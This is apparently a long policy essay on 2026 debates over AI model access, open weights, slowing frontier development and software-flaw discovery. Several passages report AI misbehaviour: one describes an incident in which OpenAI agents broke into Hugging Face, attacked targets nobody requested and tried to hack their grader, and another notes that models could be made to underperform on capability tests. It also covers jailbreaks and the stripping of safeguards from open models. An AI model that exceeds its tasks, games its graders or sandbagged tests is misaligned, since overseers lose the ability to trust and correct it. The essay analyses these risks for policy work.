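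In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June. It collects reports of vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. CyberScoop reports that, according to a senior official, it would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. According to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*, the White House didn't say which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, and nothing in the announcement suggested that Gold Eagle could force a company to fix anything.

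Later that month CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak required government approval, and that the White House called participation voluntary. Two unnamed people told CNBC about the approval requirement. Both accounts could be true, since a developer might join voluntarily and still be unable to add a partner over the government's objection. Anthropic's October rules confirm at least the joint review of applicants for its most permissive tier.

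The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing models. It did not disclose the document, the tests or the date on which companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could qualify. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an adversary could learn what the government fears most. It is harder to see why the procedure for choosing partners needs the same secrecy. Smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.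 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A company without regular contact with officials presumably has the most trouble finding out what rules it will face.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stick with self-regulation. The phrase "morally binding" overstates the agreement, which Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls a nonbinding accord.

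The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company agreed to do the following:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
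| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments only partly address the worry that developers judge their own products, because each company hires its own auditor. They are the government's most public agreement with the industry, and they cover how companies supervise themselves. They don't address who may use a model, even though officials had blocked or approved particular groups of users over the preceding summer.

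### The objections, and how officials reply

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive can now take a model off the market without publishing its reasons, meeting a threshold or offering an appeal. The most relevant reply came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security. He told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the June directive and weren't required to (S&P Global, 2026). That may be legally correct, but it doesn't address whether a review would have been wise. The president had just asked the NSA to judge which models had dangerous cyber abilities, so it was an obvious place to get a second opinion.

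The missing threshold matters because the government could adopt either of two very different tests. Hoefer describes one that asks whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing models allow, and another that asks only whether it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by claiming that other models could find the same flaws, which is relevant only under the first test. That test would keep controls rare, but officials would need to know in detail what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates models before release, but Hoefer says the government has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

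Cato somewhat overstates the problem when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts. Legion LegalTech did sue, and Lutnick explained in his letter how Anthropic could apply for a licence. But an applicant has to persuade the same department that imposed the restriction, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than the 18 days that the restriction lasted. The executive order, by its own terms, also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

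Cato's complaint about pressure is more convincing. Officials describe the testing framework and the vetting of partners as voluntary, and the companies publicly welcomed the June order. But according to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", and that it has many other tools. A company would have to guess how much cooperation is enough. Regulators always bargain with the threat of penalties, as a supporter of executive power could point out, but a company can usually look up what the law requires and refuse anything beyond it.

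Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the administration's approach is volatile and that this undercuts safety efforts abroad as well. Lutnick's explanation of the withdrawal is a partial defence, since an official who lifts a restriction after reassessing the risk is doing what he should. The defence would be more convincing if he had said what would lead him to restrict a model again.

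Cato also fears for free speech, arguing that the First Amendment protects much of what people do with AI and that a president could use the same loosely defined powers to punish a developer whose model seems "too woke". The June letter, as reported, concerned foreign military intelligence, not the models' opinions, so the danger is how a later official might use the precedent. A statute could reduce that danger by limiting the power to named threats, such as cyberattacks, and requiring officials to give reasons that a judge could examine. Officials could still give a security reason for a political decision, but they would have to defend that reason in court.

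## The view that capabilities should stay widely available

Some people trust neither developers nor governments to choose who gets a capability. They want anyone who may need it to be able to get it, the law to punish people who cause harm, and governments to fund systems that can withstand attacks. Some of them would accept hosted access open to every customer. Others insist on open weights, because a provider can change a hosted model or switch it off.

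Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, provided much of the theory behind this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they consider nonproliferation, or keeping the technology from spreading, infeasible and probably counterproductive. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan advises policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience here means a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

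The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defends keeping capabilities widely available. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed through treaties, inspections and decades of diplomacy. Those efforts worked to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps research too. If it relied on scarcity alone, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy before anyone had prepared.

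This is a good argument against permanent restrictions but a weaker one against temporary ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and that limits on access might help in the short run. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. So part of the disagreement is about whether people would use the extra months to repair software or rely on the restrictions instead.

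### Why more people should have the tools

Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies all need to defend themselves, and no company or ministry can vet them all quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but, for this reason, insufficient. Vetting has also been slow for supporters of openness. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance lists more than 100 companies and that "hundreds and hundreds" more are waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy said there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this", so he too apparently thinks some sorting is necessary, at least for membership of a group that shares defences.

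Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it crashes. These have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites. The precedent is encouraging but not close, because a fuzzer leaves most of the work of writing an exploit to its user, whereas Mythos Preview can do that work itself.

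Another argument is that if only a few companies and agencies have the best models, everyone else depends on their goodwill. The Stimson Center says that the June order against Anthropic showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at will, and that they may choose Chinese models instead. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August essay that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger. Meta had released its flagship as a closed model in April, though it has since promised to publish the weights.

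Open weights spread this power only partly. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A small firm would have to rent that hardware, often from one of the same large companies. But it could change suppliers and keep the same model, which a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can't do.

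Supporters also expect outsiders to find faults that a developer's own staff miss. The Stimson Center compares this with open-source software, where many programmers can look for bugs, though it concedes that a single company may do better. Researchers outside Anthropic found the Fable 5 jailbreak without having the model's weights, so hosted access allows some outside scrutiny. But weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. NDTV cites a study in which open models featured in 44% of this year's research papers that used a single model family. Faults are harder to fix in a model than in open-source software, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code. People who have downloaded a dangerous model also don't have to install a safer one.

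### Punish the act, harden the target

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting a model burdens its developer and honest users instead of the person who uses it to do harm. They cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime simply to distribute bomb-making information online, but the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

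Their other precedent is encryption. The US government restricted its export, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Civil-liberties authors worry about similar overreach now. The Cato Institute says the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice.

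Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught, and many attackers work anonymously or from countries that won't extradite them. It also comes too late for the victims of a biological attack. This is why the camp emphasizes resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and schools, rewards for people who report flaws, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

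But somebody has to pay for resilience measures and carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government isn't known for this kind of work, and that restricting a few companies is tempting because the executive branch can do it alone. The Stimson Center fears that restricting models draws money and attention away from resilience. It reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency for 2027. The proposed cut shows that the government neglected resilience, but not that restrictions were the cause. A government that neither restricted models nor built resilience would leave people worse off.

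### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They warned that "premature restrictions" would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories (Truthout, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*). OpenAI eventually signed, and Google reportedly did too.

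Some critics go further and say that the large laboratories want safety rules to keep out competitors. AI Central, a small newsletter, makes this charge about the September accord with the White House. It says the signatories already had the internal teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the accord describes. If lawmakers later turned these measures into law, as the text suggests they might, smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch. AI Central adds that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has publicly called the laboratories' safety campaign a "moat" against competitors.

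The mechanism is plausible, since a fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. But the accord is poor evidence of a plot against open models, because Nvidia and Meta signed it too. And a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Lawmakers can limit large companies' advantage by applying the strictest duties only to models above a capability threshold. This would exempt most small developers from those duties, but not those that train very capable models.

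Advocates of openness have commercial motives as well. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "Free AI should be great for chips." Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away and can undercut rivals that charge for theirs. Truthout rejects both camps' claims to serve the public, because both would leave AI privately owned and directed.

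### Why nobody can recall a published model

The main objection to open weights starts from the fact that once a developer publishes a model, anyone can save it, pass it on or build on it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. Deleting the originals would leave these in place. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies continued to circulate.

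Users can also remove the safeguards. The download doesn't include the classifiers used with a hosted model. The downloaded model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse, but a user can train this away with examples in which the model complies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little skill or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025.

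Finally, the developer of an open model can't monitor what people do with their copies or cut anyone off. Hackers have used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. A developer that misjudges an open model can only warn people, whereas the provider of a hosted model can correct the mistake, at least for future use.

### Marginal risk

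Defenders of open weights reply that the relevant danger is marginal risk, the expected harm that a release adds given the models and other tools people already have. If an attacker has a 20% chance of success with the best existing tools and a 22% chance with the new model, the release adds two percentage points to the attacker's chance of success.

Webster's analysis supports looking at it this way. When Anthropic used Mythos to find so many flaws, it also had skilled security staff and enormous computing resources. A new open model adds the most danger if some group already has the skill, resources and motive to attack and lacks only a better model.

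OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. It delayed the release for more safety tests, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for comparison keeps changing and that OpenAI judged the risk without outside oversight. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

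The shifting baseline is a serious problem because small increases accumulate. If each new open model were 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, every release would look acceptable by comparison, but after 15 releases the danger would have roughly doubled. Comparing open models with closed ones can also understate the risk. If a closed model can do something dangerous but its provider blocks most attempts, the first open model with the same ability adds a lot of risk.

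### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, addressed some of these problems in a 12-page policy that it published on 3 December 2026. The company says it will keep publishing weights because this helps research, lets outsiders check its models and allows users to keep their data under local control. But it now sets conditions. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek assigns a model a separate level in each area. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the levels:

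| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | DeepSeek also analyses how close the risk comes to its red lines, adds protections and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The committee approves, and a written internal record shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

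DeepSeek assesses whether a model is safe to release for download separately from whether it is safe to offer through its website and paid service for programmers, so a model may be safe enough to host but not to publish. Before publishing weights, the company must test the model without the filters that protect the online service (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026)). It had already reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that its R1 model was "relatively unsafe" without its external risk controls, according to tech360.tv.

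Evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. A model's reluctance to help is less reassuring when its weights are open, because users can retrain it. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages. It also records both the marginal risk and the cumulative contribution to risk, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Recording the cumulative figure is a sensible way to address the problem of small increases, provided that it can lead DeepSeek to stop a release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may suspend the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026)).

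The levels depend on what other companies have released, so the same ability could fall from L3 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. This follows from judging marginal risk, but a careless competitor's release could then lower DeepSeek's own standard. The red lines are supposed to be firmer, but DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion, as the Bulgarian outlet Actualno reports in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

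Outsiders will also struggle to check the safety margin, because the record is internal and the ethics committee is mostly DeepSeek staff. The company recently commissioned an independent assessment of one of its V4 models, and it promises to publish a summary of test results and its reasons with each model. Publishing these would be a clear improvement on usual practice. Actualno cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek hasn't withheld any particular model under the policy, so nobody yet knows whether it would give up a popular release.

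### What other Chinese developers hold back

Other Chinese companies had already begun to limit their models. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

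These companies are trying to keep most of the benefits of openness while removing the abilities that worry them most. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, says that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method eliminates the risk. The removal has to work particularly well in an open model, because users can retrain the model on whatever the developer left out. Removing the material may also make the model less useful to defenders, although Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models are better at defensive work.

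Alibaba went further and launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, though it published those of a smaller Qwen4 model in December. Safety may not be the main reason for keeping the flagship closed. Earlier in the year, Alibaba had also withheld the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, which Webster attributes to business strategy, since the company wants customers to use its large cloud service. It returned to open weights for the top version of Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host it. By the time of the latest launch, the Chinese government had proposed export restrictions on the most capable models, so Alibaba had a political reason as well as a commercial one to withhold the weights.

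## The view that development itself should be slowed or stopped

Access rules govern who can use a finished model, but those who want to slow development say the worst outcomes may not involve a customer. A developer may use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it, a foreign intelligence service may steal the weights, or the model may act on its own during testing. Vetting customers prevents none of this, so this group wants to restrict the building of more capable models.

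The main example for this view is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, though Amodei adds that it has had similar, less severe incidents.

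Internal use also matters because developers use their models to build the next ones. If models come to do this without human involvement, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, each generation could improve the next faster than people can study it. Amodei says models can't do this yet. But METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

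Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did so could still use its unreleased model to build a stronger one.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the basic argument for slowing down. Making AI safe takes time, and developers who don't have enough of it before each new stage may build something that destroys humanity. He says that people who consider this scenario realistic but still reject restraint are in effect planning to die in it. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks humans are very unlikely to lose control of AI, and Carlsmith doesn't intend it to.

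### From preparing to slow down to a ban

The mildest proposal is to prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but disagreed about using it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, and his colleague Micah Carroll, who thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

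Amodei wants to slow AI development now but not stop it. In September he proposed three steps: each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He says that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

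In November Amodei turned this into principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants regulators to be able to stop the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic itself has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to commercial pressure, though Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait.

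The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *How to pace the US frontier*. It offers the US government four options, which grow harder to carry out:

| Option | What companies would have to do | A difficulty the group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data in advance |
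| Minimum shares | Use, for example, at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Stay below a limit on existential risk, such as 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors | Companies could put pressure on the assessors, and a government could abuse their judgments |

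The group would start with the pause, replace it with either the second or the third option, and eventually move to the risk ceiling. It is confident that aggressive limits would be good once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to impose such limits today.

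In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories to the call.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed international agreements to prevent superintelligence, also considers pacing too weak. Nate Soares, its president, says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. He thinks security measures would be useless once AI began improving itself in earnest. If he is right, a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster. Amodei's plan depends on researchers learning enough during each delay to make the next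 model safe.

### How to check a limit on training

Frontier training needs large amounts of computing power, and the chips come from a specific supply chain. Carlsmith considers this a significant source of leverage, because a government can find and count large data centres more easily than it can monitor ideas.

To enforce a minimum share for customers, auditors inside the company would compare its claims with what its computers were doing. They would also need to check where its training data came from. Otherwise, a company could have a friendly firm pose as a customer, use the model to produce training data, and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' traffic.

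Suppose a company had been spending half its computing power on making its models more capable. If it had to reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, it would have at most 5% left for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% spent on them directly, so the company's effective spending on capabilities would fall from 50% of its computing power to 10%, which would slow progress a great deal but not stop it.

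Auditors will find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish what they do with the safety share. A company that secretly used it to work on capabilities would then be paying for results its competitors could use. But companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

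If the limits depend on a model's capabilities, a company also has a reason to make the model do badly on tests. Auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use other AI systems to search the company's records for signs of cheating.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. An evaluator who sees only part of the company might still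 notice a large, undeclared training run, but could miss a better training method that needs little computing power.

Checks between countries would have to be tougher than checks within one. An American company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centre to fool a regulator, but a state might. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware checks such as network taps, which monitor the data moving between machines. Carlsmith points to models for international inspection such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can only examine sites they know about, and the AI Futures Project warns of "dark compute", computing power outside the agreement that nobody monitors. It wants governments to start limiting dark compute now, before any agreement exists.

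### If rivals carry on

The most common objection is that whoever slows down will lose to someone who doesn't. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei partly agrees with the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

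Companies have the same problem with each other. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law could bind all American companies at once, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties.

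The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind in raw capabilities but would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slowing the leader would therefore slow its followers to some extent. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their model weights from a foreign state, so racing ahead might give China a better model to steal. If the companies used a slowdown to improve security, the US could even end up with a larger lead.

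The group roughly estimates that slowing development in the US would gain at most a year or so unless China also slows down. That is the low end of what Amodei hopes for. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

Whether China would agree depends partly on how it sees the race. Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. People often compare it instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race as well. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that.

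The example works only if both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in it will race regardless, and may not even want an agreement. If Trump's remark reflects his settled view, the US currently has such a government. The Chinese response was also hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development through technological barriers. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation on safety, and these aims are hard to combine.

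Since then, the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Trump could still veto such a bill.

### What a delay costs, and who gains from it

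Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a year's delay. Supporters of pacing can answer that patients and scientists would keep the existing models. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, companies would have to devote most of their computing power to customers. But existing models wouldn't help someone who needs a discovery that only a later model could make.

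Delay is justified only if it reduces the danger enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an example, that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that its risk ceiling lowers this to 40%. The case for delay is overwhelming at those odds, but someone who puts the danger at a fraction of a percent could reasonably refuse to wait.

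Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei objects to a pause mainly because of rivals, and whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, the lost benefits and his confidence that AI can be built safely must be enough for him to reject even that pause, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that confidence in Amodei's essay.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes the familiar charge that the leading companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day he published it. The rise shows that calling for a slowdown needn't hurt a company's standing with investors, though it isn't evidence of his motives.

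How much incumbents gain depends on the rule. A freeze on frontier capabilities would protect the leaders from being overtaken while they kept selling their current models. A waiting period for the most advanced models would mostly hold back the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by negligence even if they follow the rules.

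Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Mark Zuckerberg's warning in August about concentrating AI in a few companies would apply even more strongly to an international body that decided who could train a frontier model. Carlsmith supports restraint but is especially concerned that international versions of it would concentrate power. On this point, the AI Futures Project prefers fixed shares of computing power to risk assessments, because a fixed share binds every frontier company equally and a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes.

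### What happens when a pause ends

A pause on training doesn't stop people from building data centres or finding better methods. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could start using all the accumulated hardware and methods at once, and capabilities might jump faster than they would have risen without a pause. Carlsmith worries that society would have had no chance to adapt to the steps in between.

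The AI Futures Project considers this a bigger danger for international agreements, since they may last longer and leave more computing power unused. Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith describes a similar idea, in which countries deliberately build data centres that the others could attack if cooperation broke down. This arrangement would discourage a country from leaving the agreement to race ahead, but it would also let rivals cripple each other's computing in an unrelated conflict.

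Limits that governments loosen gradually are less likely to cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Requiring developers to do AI research only with older models has another advantage, because it slows progress more at high levels of capability than at low ones. Developers would still make progress, and society would see each new model before its developers could use it to build the next.

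## Whether restricting vulnerability discovery protects defenders

Much of the argument over access is about software flaws, because the ability to find them prompted most of the restrictions of 2026. Restricting that ability protects defenders if they use the extra time to repair software, and if attackers can't do the same damage without the restricted model. There is now some evidence on both points.

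### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the owner never allowed, such as reading another customer's files. A person or a model may suspect one after reading the code or seeing a fuzzer crash the program. They then have to confirm it by reproducing it, checking whether an outsider could reach the faulty code, and judging how much damage could follow. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point.

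The attacker next writes an exploit, which can take several stages, from crashing the program to controlling its memory and finally running their own code. The attacker still has to move through the victim's network, often by stealing passwords and taking over one machine after another.

A defender instead reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, who write a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. By convention, finders keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. This gives users time to update.

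Flaws don't always stay secret until a fix is released. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of a flaw in the programming language PHP leaked in October before the planned fix. In November the same research firm published a Java flaw early because its details had leaked too. A patch can also reveal the flaw, since people can compare the old code with the new. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

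### Which steps a developer can restrict

A developer can leave discovery open and restrict exploit writing and attacks on networks, as Anthropic's October rules roughly do for users' own code.

Models don't necessarily gain these abilities together, either. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model, 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Because the test supplies the flaws, it measures only what comes after discovery. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

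Refusals can also target the later steps, though imperfectly. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But defenders also need exploits to show which flaws are serious, because a model's own severity ratings can be misleading. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck compared the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

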